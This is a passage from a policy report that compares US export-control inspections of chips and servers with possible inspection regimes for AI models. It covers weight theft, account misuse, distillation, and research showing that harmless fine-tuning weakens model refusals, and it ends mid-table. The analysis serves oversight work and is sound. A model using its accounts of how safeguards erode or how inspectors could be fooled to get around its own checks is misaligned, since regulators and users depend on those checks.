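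The 157 files overrepresent problem cases, because the auditors took every check with a bad or incomplete result and only 25 of the 544 favorable ones. The missing documents therefore don't show how many favorable ratings were wrong. Neither of the inspector general's 2026 audits repeated GAO's most revealing step, visiting the companies to ask what the inspectors had done.

### Checks that stayed open or never happened

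The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined what happened to all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Auditors compared the records with BIS's deadlines and interviewed staff about the delays.

Auditors found 99 checks still open in the case system, many long after they should have been closed. For 23 of them, nobody had made the visit. The goods concerned were worth about $1.75 million in total, so most of the shipments were small, but BIS had selected them for checks because it considered them risky.

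Most of the other 76 checks had taken place, but specialists had not finished rating them and sending them to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this after a favorable result and five days after an unfavorable or incomplete one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years.

BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The case system can't alert anyone to overdue checks, so supervisors had to open the records one by one to find them. BIS told the auditors it planned to replace its systems instead of adding alerts to the existing one. It agreed to monitor checks from approval to closure. It disputed the finding that it had not done enough to enforce controls on China, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work. This is a fair objection to the wording, but it doesn't explain why 23 approved visits never happened.

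This audit and GAO's measure the rate of checking differently, so the two rates cannot show whether checking became more or less common after 2002. GAO divided 428 checks by 7,680 licenses and got 6 percent. The inspector general divided 642 checks by about 9.3 million exports, which gives about seven checks per 100,000 exports. The second rate is much lower mainly because it is based on exports rather than licenses. Most exports need no license, and one license can cover several shipments. In its response to the May 2026 audit, BIS also pointed out that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many, such as farm products, pose little security risk.

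The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020), an earlier audit covering fiscal years 2015 to 2017, found similar problems. It identified 27 checks that had preliminary ratings but were still open in April 2018. Two dated from fiscal 2012 and concerned exports from 2010 and 2011. The government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so it would normally have been too late to act on either.

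The same audit shows how poor records can hide delays. For 1,440 of the 3,106 checks completed in those years, the system gave the same date for opening and closing, so to a manager they would have appeared to take no more than a day. Agents who travel from the United States to make checks were supposed to report within 30 days of each trip, but did so for only ten of 39 trips. For seven trips, specialists entered the results more than a year later.

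BIS promised in 2020 to write standard procedures. In the May 2026 report, the auditors found that the resulting guides explained how to enter data but not how to choose shipments to check. BIS has now agreed to write more complete guides.

### What followed a bad result

A check can protect the license system only if officials act on the results. According to GAO, 81 checks worldwide had unfavorable results in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, and Commerce responded by putting 53 companies on its watch list. The list, which isn't public, prompts licensing officers to look harder at a company's next application, but they can still approve it.

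A senior Commerce official told GAO that an unfavorable check was the opinion of two individuals, whereas a licensing decision had gone through several departments. GAO tried to find out how many of the companies had received licenses after an unfavorable check, but could not do so from Commerce's database. The database also didn't record what had prompted each investigation, though officials said that no enforcement case closed by then had started with a post-shipment check.

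It is hard to defend leaving companies off the watch list, because an entry takes little effort and only ensures that the next licensing officer knows about an earlier visit. It does not punish the company. Punishment is harder to justify after one visit, because the officer may have misunderstood what they saw and prosecutors need evidence that will hold up in court.

BIS nevertheless seems to have left companies off the watch list for years. In a 2012 audit, GAO gave Commerce 26 end-use checks with unfavorable results and could not confirm that Commerce had added any of the companies involved to the list, although its guidance required it. The State Department, which runs similar checks on arms exports, had added nine of 11 parties to its list or updated their entries. Both groups came from samples too small to generalize from.

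The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit on Russia and Belarus has the most detailed figures. It examined all 94 checks that BIS had rated "unverified", meaning the officer could not complete them. BIS told the auditors that a company should go on the watch list within days of such a result.

| When BIS put the company on the watch list | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Promptly | 26 |
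| 60 to 180 days after closing the check | 20 |
| 180 to 365 days after | 10 |
| More than a year after | 23 |
| Never | 15 |

The longest delay was 706 days. BIS added 19 of the companies only after the auditors asked whether they were on the list. It plausibly blamed the delays on its heavy workload as sanctions on Russia expanded, but a company that had dodged an inspection could have applied for another license in the meantime without anyone noticing. Seven of the 38 checks with unfavorable results had not led to the preliminary investigation that BIS's rules require.

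The China audit found similar problems among the checks that were still open. In 13 cases with bad or incomplete results, specialists had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list, and in five they had not started a preliminary investigation. BIS corrected the 13 cases during the audit. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General doesn't say how many checks had bad results in total, so these numbers don't give a failure rate.

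### Conditions that BIS removed

An inspector can enforce only the conditions that appear on the license. In a 2025 review, GAO reported that BIS had sometimes removed conditions after other departments had agreed to them. Defense Department officials identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed one or more conditions settled by an interagency committee, without consulting anyone. They found the removals by accident while looking up old licenses as precedents for new applications.

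BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven licenses. It said the conditions on three of them repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and those on the other two concerned items or uses outside the transaction. BIS relied on a memorandum about standard license terms that it had sent to the departments in 2014. Defense officials told GAO that the memorandum was outdated and confusing, and that leaders of both agencies agreed it did not let BIS remove conditions on its own.

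BIS may well have had sound reasons in each case, and GAO did not find that any of the removals had led to misuse. Seven licenses are also few compared with the roughly 38,000 applications that BIS processed in 2023, though nobody appears to have searched systematically for others. But the departments that had asked for the conditions thought they were in force. An officer who visited one of these buyers with the final license would have had no reason to check the missing conditions, and could have reported full compliance.

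BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to refer such disagreements to the interagency committee instead of removing the conditions. GAO doubted that this would be enough, because the committee had already decided the seven cases. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before making any change, and Commerce agreed.

### A rule that every computer be checked

One response to a low rate of checking is to check everything, which Congress tried for powerful computers. The government stopped requiring licenses for most sales of these computers to civilian buyers in 1996, and in 1997 it emerged that several machines had gone to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. A November 1997 law therefore required Commerce to verify every computer above a certain speed that US companies exported to 50 countries, whether or not the sale needed a license. The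 implementing rule, published in the Federal Register (1998), required exporters to report each shipment within 30 days.

Officers had to record the machine's serial number and location, judge whether the buyer was using it as stated, and ask whether anyone had remote access to it and for what purpose. GAO, which reviewed the first year in 1999, noted that such a visit confirms where a computer is but can establish its use only "to the extent practical". A machine processing bank transactions during the visit might have been simulating missile flight the week before.

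Commerce completed 104 checks on the 390 computers exported in the first year, or 27 percent. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999), a press release from the agency now called BIS, gives rounded figures for the second year. The results for China differed greatly from those for other countries.

| | Computers exported | Checks made |
|---|---|---|
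| First year, China | 191 | 1 |
| First year, other countries | 199 | 103 |
| Second year, China | 473 | 46 |
| Second year, other countries | About 225 | About 195 |

Some of the second-year checks may have been on computers exported in the first year, so the last two rows don't give exact coverage. But outside China, Commerce seems to have gone from checking about half of the computers to checking most of them. A legal duty to check everything produced far more checking than the 6 percent rate GAO later found for licenses in general.

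In China, the main obstacle was access. China's government, citing its sovereignty, allowed no checks until June 1998, and 105 of the unchecked computers had arrived before then. That month the two governments made a legally non-binding arrangement that permitted visits under certain conditions. Another 82 computers were not covered because the exporters had not obtained a Chinese end-user certificate, a document that made later visits possible. Commerce did not require exporters to get one until early 1999. These 187 computers accounted for almost two-thirds of the checks that Commerce failed to complete in the first year.

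Commerce thought the law was counterproductive. William Reinsch, the official in charge of export administration, wanted his staff to choose the most important checks. He said that checking every computer was impossible with the available resources, so the destination country could "pick and choose which computers it permits us to see". Most visits were to banks, telecommunications companies, insurers and railroads, some of which were inspected several times because they had ordered several machines. Computers were also getting faster, so by late 1999 the rule covered some desktop workstations that cost less than $5,000.

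GAO was less convinced that the law had displaced more valuable work. Commerce could not identify any check it had dropped to do the ones the law required.

The first year's results also show why a regulator should publish unfinished checks along with completed ones. Commerce reported to Congress that all 104 completed checks were favorable, but an unfinished check had found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently illegally.

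Access to other countries varied. When GAO reviewed the checks again in 2003, the Chinese government still limited their number each year and required Commerce to follow a set procedure for arranging them. India had refused access to some facilities and items, but in May 2003 it let agents into every facility they asked to see. Russia and Hong Kong did not require advance notice, though some Russian government bodies wanted it. These arrangements may have changed a lot since then. Access was still a constraint in 2026, when BIS cited it as a reason for not setting a target number of checks.

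### Random and targeted checks

The effectiveness of a 6 percent checking rate depends on how officials choose whom to visit. If they choose licenses at random, a firm that diverts goods under a single license has a 6 percent chance of a visit. If the firm diverts goods under ten licenses, its chance of at least one visit rises to about 46 percent, because the chance that all ten escape is 0.94^10, or about 54 percent.

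These are only the chances of a visit. If an inspector recognizes a diversion on one visit in three, the chance of catching the ten-license firm falls to about 18 percent. One in three may be generous for an agent who visits the importer's office but doesn't see the goods. In this example, tripling the chance that each visit recognizes a diversion would help about as much as tripling the number of visits, so better inspections and more inspections can partly substitute for each other.

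BIS selects shipments by item, destination, intended use and the companies involved, rather than at random. If 50 of 1,000 licenses involve diversion and staff can make 60 visits, random selection would reach three of the 50 on average. If analysts can identify 200 risky licenses that include 40 of the 50, and staff make all their visits within that group, each license in it has a 30 percent chance of a visit, and the visits would reach about 12 of the bad ones. A firm with ten licenses in the risky group would have a 97 percent chance of at least one visit. Licenses outside the group would get no visits, so firms could avoid checks if they worked out what puts a license in it.

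Targeting also makes the results unrepresentative. In this example, a fifth of the visits would go to licenses that involve diversion, although only a twentieth of all licenses do. Anyone who generalized from the visits would think diversion was four times as common as it is. The same caution applies to the figures in GAO's 2012 audit. Between 2008 and 2010, a third of the checks in 13 countries known as transit points for diverted goods had unfavorable results. That is much worse than the overall record, but Commerce had concentrated on these countries because it expected trouble there. Also, 94 percent of the unfavorable post-shipment checks in these countries concerned goods exported without a license, so those results are weak evidence of how well license holders keep to their conditions.

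BIS used a similar figure to defend its work on Russia and Belarus. Of 676 checks, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, and BIS argued that the non-favorable rate of almost 20 percent showed that the checks were effective. The rate suggests that analysts chose what to check better than random selection would have. But most of the non-favorable results came from incomplete checks, and the rate does not cover shipments that nobody visited.

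BIS's targeting is difficult to judge because its specialists kept no record of how they chose what to check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed all eight of them. Most did not mention using BIS's official targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a risk assessment for their region. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

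The auditors recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying an arbitrary number would encourage staff to rush inspections to meet it. The experience with computers partly supports this, since a fixed requirement sent officers back to the same banks. But the auditors had asked for an analysis, not a quota, and they noted that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. Without that analysis, BIS can't say what its current number of checks achieves or what it would gain from more.

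A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing a small share of its checks at random and the rest by risk. The random checks would find fewer violations, but over several years they would give an unbiased estimate of how common violations are. They would also give every company some chance of a visit.

### Which failures carry over to AI models

The shortage of checks is the easiest of these failures to avoid with a hosted model. BIS has to choose among millions of exports, whereas a regulator would probably have only a few approved models and could test each of them every month. An inspector would still have to choose which recipients' accounts to examine, because each institution cleared to use Mythos 5 might have hundreds of employees with access.

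Foreign governments would also have less power to obstruct these checks. China could keep American officers away from a computer in Shanghai, but an inspector can send test requests to a US developer's model from an office in Washington. Access would remain a problem if the check required visiting a foreign customer or data center, and the problem would be far worse for an open-weight model.

AI inspections could produce the same vague favorable ratings as export checks. An official could visit a developer, hear that the safety classifier is on, see a model with the right name and record a good result, much as agents did with the Russian cameras. The remedy is to record a separate result for each condition, with the evidence for it, and to allow "not checked" as an answer, so that a single favorable rating can't hide problems or missing checks. For Larkfield, the invented developer with three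 conditions, an inspector might confirm that the classifier is on for the public website, find two unexplained accounts on the list of 40 organizations, and report that nobody had checked whether the company had retrained the model.

Checking only the developer's office would be much like inspecting the importer instead of the end user, because it could miss a cloud reseller whose customers reach the model without the classifier. Lack of technical training would probably matter more for AI safeguards than it did for goods, because agents already found software conditions among the hardest to assess.

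BIS's removal of agreed conditions shows the risk in any approval whose terms can change by letter or in private conversation. The inspector needs a dated list of the conditions in force, and every agency that relied on a condition needs to know when it changes. The developer should also report its own changes, such as retraining a model or adjusting a classifier, so that the regulator knows what to test again. Similar reports from exporters worked well under the computer rule because they gave Commerce a complete list of shipments to check against.

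An AI regulator might lose track of bad results less often than an export licensing agency does, since it would oversee only a handful of developers. Acting on those results could be harder, however, because withdrawing a popular model would cut off every customer who depends on it, whereas refusing an export license to one foreign buyer affects few other people. Officials may therefore be reluctant to withdraw a model over a moderate failure. They would probably need smaller penalties that they could use quickly, such as a deadline for repairs or a temporary limit on new customers.

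Delays in checking would do much more harm with a hosted model than with a machine tool. A check that stayed open for a year, as 38 of the China checks did, might end up rating safeguards that the developer had already replaced many times.

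## Criminal cases and company reports on diversion

Auditors of export checks mostly found visits that officials had missed, delayed or rated too generously. Criminal cases add evidence that some recipients prepare for an inspection to deceive the inspector. The most important case so far involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers containing Nvidia's AI chips. US companies need a license to send the most advanced of these chips to China.

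### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send Supermicro's servers to China without a license. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant.

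Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives at a firm in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, where brokers had found the customers. Supermicro's compliance staff received false documents showing Company-1 as the end user.

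Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The announcement doesn't give the number of those servers that reached China, but it does give a figure for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States allegedly went there.

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and Alibaba as one of several final customers. Its sources are unnamed, and US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

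Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he made the plea under a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin wrote in October that Chang had not appeared in court, which fits better with the Justice Department's description of him as a fugitive.

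Sun's plea is much stronger evidence than the indictment that a scheme existed. It doesn't settle what Liaw or Chang did.

### Whether anyone's checks caught the scheme

Supermicro's compliance team had doubts about Company-1 long before the arrests. The dates below come from Bloomberg's account of the indictment and, for the December inspection, AsiaOne's.

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | Company-1 brings in nearly $100 million of Supermicro's revenue for the quarter |
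| October 2024 | Supermicro audits Company-1 because of the rapid growth, and temporarily pauses shipments |
| April 2025 | The compliance team pauses shipments again but soon lifts the hold |
| August 2025 | Supermicro's auditors visit warehouses where the group has staged dummy servers |
| Several days later | BIS asks Supermicro to hold all shipments to Company-1 |
| December 2025 | A Commerce officer inspects the servers, and the group stages dummies again |

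The dummies were thousands of non-working replicas. Before the December inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then made false statements to the officer about servers that were already in China.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court papers, describes the December visit as a post-shipment verification. BIS had asked for the hold about four months earlier, so the visit can't have been what first made it suspicious. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't give the reason for that request or the result of the inspection. Supermicro (2026) wrote in a letter to stakeholders that the schemes "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". That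 suggests the dummies worked at least once, though the company had an interest in describing the fraud as hard to detect.

If the officer recognized the dummies as fakes, the check may have helped the prosecution, but it came too late to stop the shipments. Officials check so few shipments that they could easily have missed this customer.

The company's audits were weak in a different way, because people with an interest in the sales could influence them. The summary of the court papers describes allegations that Liaw and Chang worked to get shipment holds removed, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases. Company-1 also allegedly paid for an auditor's entertainment during the August visit.

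An inspector who expected dummy servers could have detected them fairly easily by switching some machines on. If only a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, an inspector who tried to start 29 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If nearly all were dummies, two or three attempts would probably be enough. Checking the serial number of every server in the building would not have exposed the dummies, because their stickers were genuine or looked genuine.

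A developer could mislead an inspector about a hosted model in much the same way, by showing the approved version on computers that don't serve customers. This is another reason to send unannounced test requests from ordinary accounts.

### Remote access to chips in foreign data centers

US law has generally allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced Nvidia chips that stay in data centers abroad, according to Bloomberg. A company can then train or run a model on them over the internet without smuggling any chips into China.

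On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule to restrict remote access to American AI technology. An interim final rule takes effect on publication, while the public can still comment. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

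The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 is a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The requirement applies whether the companies get access directly or through another firm. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

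The duty continues after delivery. If a data center that already has the chips later starts selling significant computing power to a covered company, its owner or operator may then need a license. Data centers that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days from its effective date to get a license, or they face restrictions on future exports. The rule is a closer model for AI approvals than an ordinary export license because it regulates a service that can change from month to month.

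The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with a U.S. headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

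The new rule might have stopped the alleged Supermicro scheme, but only if someone had verified the information in the license application. If Company-1 was in Thailand, Supermicro apparently needed no license to ship to it. The US government had planned or considered controls on chip shipments to Thailand three times without adopting them. Under the new rule, someone would have had to apply for a license and name the end user before the servers left, and BIS could have made a pre-license check. But the group allegedly had false leases and other documents ready for Supermicro's compliance team, and could have sent similar ones to BIS.

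Data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in the covered countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This should help identify a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. It may be less effective against a local firm that has no Chinese owner but is willing to buy on a Chinese customer's behalf, which is the role prosecutors describe for Company-1. To find such a front, a data center would have to compare what a customer uses with what its business plausibly needs. It would also have to add up the use of related customers, because several modest accounts could together use a significant amount.

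Imports by OBON rose steeply in April and May 2025, just before the United States was due to start requiring permits for AI chip sales to Thailand under a rule it then scrapped. The alleged $510 million diversion happened in the same weeks. Announcing a control in advance gives buyers a reason to hurry, so a regulator should look closely at orders or new accounts in the last weeks before a condition takes effect.

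### Stolen weights

When the controlled item is a model instead of a server, it can be diverted in three main ways. Someone can steal the weights, get access through an account that the approval doesn't cover, or use the model's answers to train a rival model. The chip prosecutions help show what evidence an inspector would need for each, though they give no estimate of how common any of them is.

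The alleged Supermicro scheme needed dummy servers to hide that the real ones were missing. Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, so any evidence of theft is in records of who opened the files and how much data left the network.

The size of a model's files helps a little against theft, because large files take longer to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outbound traffic from the computers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about nine days, giving its security staff much more time to notice. A regulator could ask for such a limit as a condition of approval and check the network settings, which is easier than proving that no theft has occurred.

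Insiders are a particular concern, since two of the three people charged in the Supermicro case held senior posts at the company. A developer's access logs are weak evidence if the people who can copy the weights can also edit the logs. An inspector would want a different team, or an outside company, to keep a second set of logs.

Model theft is also harder to reverse than server smuggling. Officials can stop others from using a smuggled server by seizing it. If they find a stolen copy of a model, they cannot know how many other copies exist, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards trained into it. A regulator should therefore treat a confirmed theft as a permanent failure of the recipients condition, even if the police recover the files.

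### False accounts, resellers and contractors

Access through someone else's account most closely resembles the alleged use of Company-1. The developer sees an acceptable customer while somebody else uses the model. The account holder might have lied about who it is, resold its access, or given a contractor more access than the approval allows.

Supermicro had to send auditors to find out what had happened to its servers, but the developer of a hosted model receives every request and can look for use that doesn't fit the customer. If a hospital with 50 approved users suddenly sends as many requests as a large software company, the developer should ask why. Company-1's purchases raised a similar question, since it allegedly needed false leases to explain where so many servers would go.

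The hospital might have an innocent explanation, such as an automated program that checks its systems all night. When few accounts are misused, most flagged accounts may be legitimate. Suppose the 40 organizations approved to use Heron, the invented model with a restricted version, have 5,000 accounts in total, and outsiders use ten of them. A monitoring system that flags 90 percent of misused accounts and 2 percent of legitimate ones would flag nine of the ten, along with about 100 others. Only about one flag in 12 would be correct, so Larkfield, Heron's developer, would need staff to investigate the flags, and an inspector would need to check that the staff had done so.

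Some facts about users are hard for a developer to establish. In June, Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities in real time, and a reseller adds another company between the developer and the user. An approval could require resellers to pass on each customer's identity, or it could forbid resale of the restricted version. A ban is much easier to check, because an inspector could try to buy access from a reseller, and any successful purchase would be a breach.

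An approval needs more careful wording about contractors, because an approved organization may have good reasons to use them. A power company, for example, might hire a security firm to search its software for flaws. If the approval covers only the power company's employees, the firm would breach it by using the model. If it covers anyone working on the company's systems, the firm can use the model for that job but not for its other clients, and an inspector would have to check the purpose of the requests as well as the name on the account.

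### Training a rival model on the outputs

A company can also collect a model's answers to many questions and train its own model to give similar ones, a method called distillation. The company never obtains the original model's weights, but its own model may gain some of the original's abilities without any of the safeguards that the developer put around the original.

All four checks could miss a customer collecting the model's answers to improve a rival model. The approved model still runs on the developer's computers with its safeguards on, so the identity and configuration checks find no problem. The classifier may work perfectly and still allow the questions, because a question about ordinary programming is harmless, even though thousands of good answers can improve a rival's programming. The recipients check could also find no problem if the customer is approved.

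A regulator that wants to prevent this has to write a condition on how customers may use the outputs. To check compliance, an inspector would look for evidence across many accounts, such as a large volume of requests that systematically cover a subject and serve no obvious business purpose. Legitimate customers also send requests in bulk, for example to test a product, so this evidence will often be ambiguous.

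Evidence from the rival model is also ambiguous. If the model repeats unusual phrases or mistakes from the original, its developer may have trained it on the original's answers. But people often post AI answers online, and a company that trains on public web pages will pick some up unintentionally. A watermark in the original's outputs might strengthen the case if it survived training, but it would not show who had collected the answers.

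Anthropic's June 30 promise to report significant patterns of misuse illustrates the drafting problem. A large effort to copy Fable 5's abilities would probably count, but a regulator couldn't be sure that Anthropic would agree, or know how large an effort had to be before Anthropic would report it. A clearer condition would define the activity, set a threshold for reporting it, such as a number of requests from linked accounts, and give a deadline for the report.

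Control of computing power can help here, because a company that has collected millions of answers still needs chips to train on them. The November rule is partly meant to stop companies in the covered countries from renting enough chips abroad to train advanced models. This obstacle still works if the developer fails to notice the requests, but it doesn't affect a rival with enough chips of its own.

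### Recipient conditions after open-weight release

A condition that limits who may have a model can't be enforced once its weights are published, because people who download them can pass them on without telling the developer. An inspector could still find out who downloaded the weights from the developer's website, but that would identify only some early recipients, so it wouldn't establish who has the model.

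Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Export controls can still work, the paper argues, at the right chokepoints, which are places that an item or activity must pass through and that a government can watch.

The clearest point of control is the decision to publish, because a regulator that wants to limit who receives a model has to act before it is published. Another is hardware. A large model needs powerful chips to run, and the Commerce Department wants its November rule to limit running advanced models as well as training them. A third is the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, since they have accounts and can refuse service. None of these restores the original condition. A small model may run on an ordinary computer, and the November rule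 applies only to significant volumes of computing power, so a lone user with a few rented chips would probably be outside it.

A developer could send the weights to a limited number of organizations under contract. This may be necessary for customers that can't send their data to an outside company. But each recipient has to guard a full copy. If 40 organizations hold the weights and each has a 1 percent chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 33 percent within one year and about 55 percent within two. One leak is enough to make the limit meaningless, so an inspector would have to check the security of all 40. With a hosted model, the inspector would only have to check the security of the developer and any cloud company that runs the model for it.

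### Diversion that nobody caught

The court cases involve only people who were caught, and they may be very different from those who weren't. Company-1 was hard to overlook because it was once Supermicro's 11th most profitable customer. A firm that bought a few dozen servers a year might never have worried the compliance team.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 small smuggling schemes and five large ones, and officials catch 5 percent of the small schemes and 60 percent of the large ones. They would catch five small schemes and three large ones. Someone who studied only these eight cases would think that more than a third of schemes were large, when the true share is under 5 percent.

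Epoch AI, a research organization, used a model to estimate that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If a server costs between $25,000 and $40,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, all of Company-1's purchases in the Supermicro case would come to between about 60,000 and 100,000 H100s, or roughly 10 to 15 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate. Even this case, the biggest, would be a fairly small part of the total, though both figures are uncertain and the court case may have influenced Epoch AI's estimate.

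A week before Sun's plea, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. Bloomberg counted five US chip diversion cases between August 2025 and March 2026. The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of whether smuggling is increasing, because investigators may also be getting better at finding it.

Clean results from a company's own investigations also call for caution. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that a Supermicro board member reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 and found no evidence of attempts to evade the controls. According to court records, the alleged smuggling scheme was under way at the time. Even if a tenth of all transactions had been corrupt, a random sample of 11 would have had about a 31 percent chance of including none of them. A reviewer who did pick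 one might have seen only its false paperwork.

Developers' reports on the misuse of their models will have the same bias. A developer can count the false accounts it closed but not the ones it never noticed, and it chooses which incidents to publish. If it reports twice as many closures as last year, a regulator can't tell whether misuse doubled or detection improved.

A regulator could better estimate the missed share by running its own tests. It could have 20 testers seek access to a restricted model under false pretenses, without warning the staff who review accounts, and count how many the developer stops. If the developer stops 18, the true share of such attempts it stops is probably between 68 and 99 percent. The share could be lower for professional smugglers, who may be more patient and better funded than the testers.

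## Experiments on how fine-tuning weakens safeguards

A customer who passes every identity check can still weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for an ordinary job. An approval has to account for three cases. Someone may deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. A company may fine-tune a model for a task such as answering insurance questions and remove some refusals as a side effect. Or the developer may update its own model and unexpectedly change its behavior.

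In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on a few harmful examples could remove its refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken them too. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, but did not test this.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. They sent each version 288 harmful requests and had AI judges label the answers. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

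The table covers the 105 versions made from seven of the models with a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Each version was fine-tuned on 1,600 examples.

| Training data | Versions with weaker refusals | Median rise in harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
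| Coding instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| Math problems and medical exam questions | 3 of 42 | A few points at most, except in one model |

The type of data matters, but a regulator can't assume that any type is safe. Fine-tuning on math problems left the rate almost unchanged in six of the seven models but raised it by 23 to 35 points in the seventh. Results also varied by chance. When the researchers trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

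To find out what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on the original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The models had kept the distinction, since at the end of the user's request the probes separated the two kinds about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that helped with 92 percent of harmful requests.

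The difference appeared a moment later, just before the model began its answer, when harmful requests had started to look more like harmless ones. Versions with weaker refusals kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation between the two, compared with 87 percent in the others, and the requests that a model went on to help with had shifted the most. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning breaks the path from recognizing harm to refusing but leaves the recognition in place.

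This fits the common view that safety training mostly affects how a model begins its answers. Harmless examples all teach the model to begin by helping, so they could plausibly weaken its habit of beginning with a refusal. But Cao and colleagues don't claim that the internal change causes the weaker refusals, and they leave open why some data sets do more damage than others. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations researchers have proposed. For example, safety training may depend on a small share of the weights, or fine-tuning may pull the model back toward what it learned in its much larger initial training.

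Choosing fine-tuning data unrelated to safety may not protect a model's safeguards, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why. Training can start in a direction that leaves the safety-relevant weights alone, but its path curves and can later change them. A check of the data, or of the first few training steps, could therefore miss damage that comes later.

### Equal scores at approval, different durability

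*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) is a clear warning for anyone approving a model on its test results. It describes a new way of making models safe. The researchers started with a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, that no longer refused harmful requests. They used probes to detect harmful content and trained the model to reduce what the probes detected, updating the probes as the model changed.

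They then fine-tuned the resulting models, and the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the same 400 harmless conversations. They gave each model 40 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT scale, on which a refusal scores 0 and a specific, convincing answer scores close to 1. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning three times, with the same data in a different order and different random starting values, and averaged the results.

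| Model | Score before | Score after 400 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ordinary safety training | 0.11 | 0.12 |
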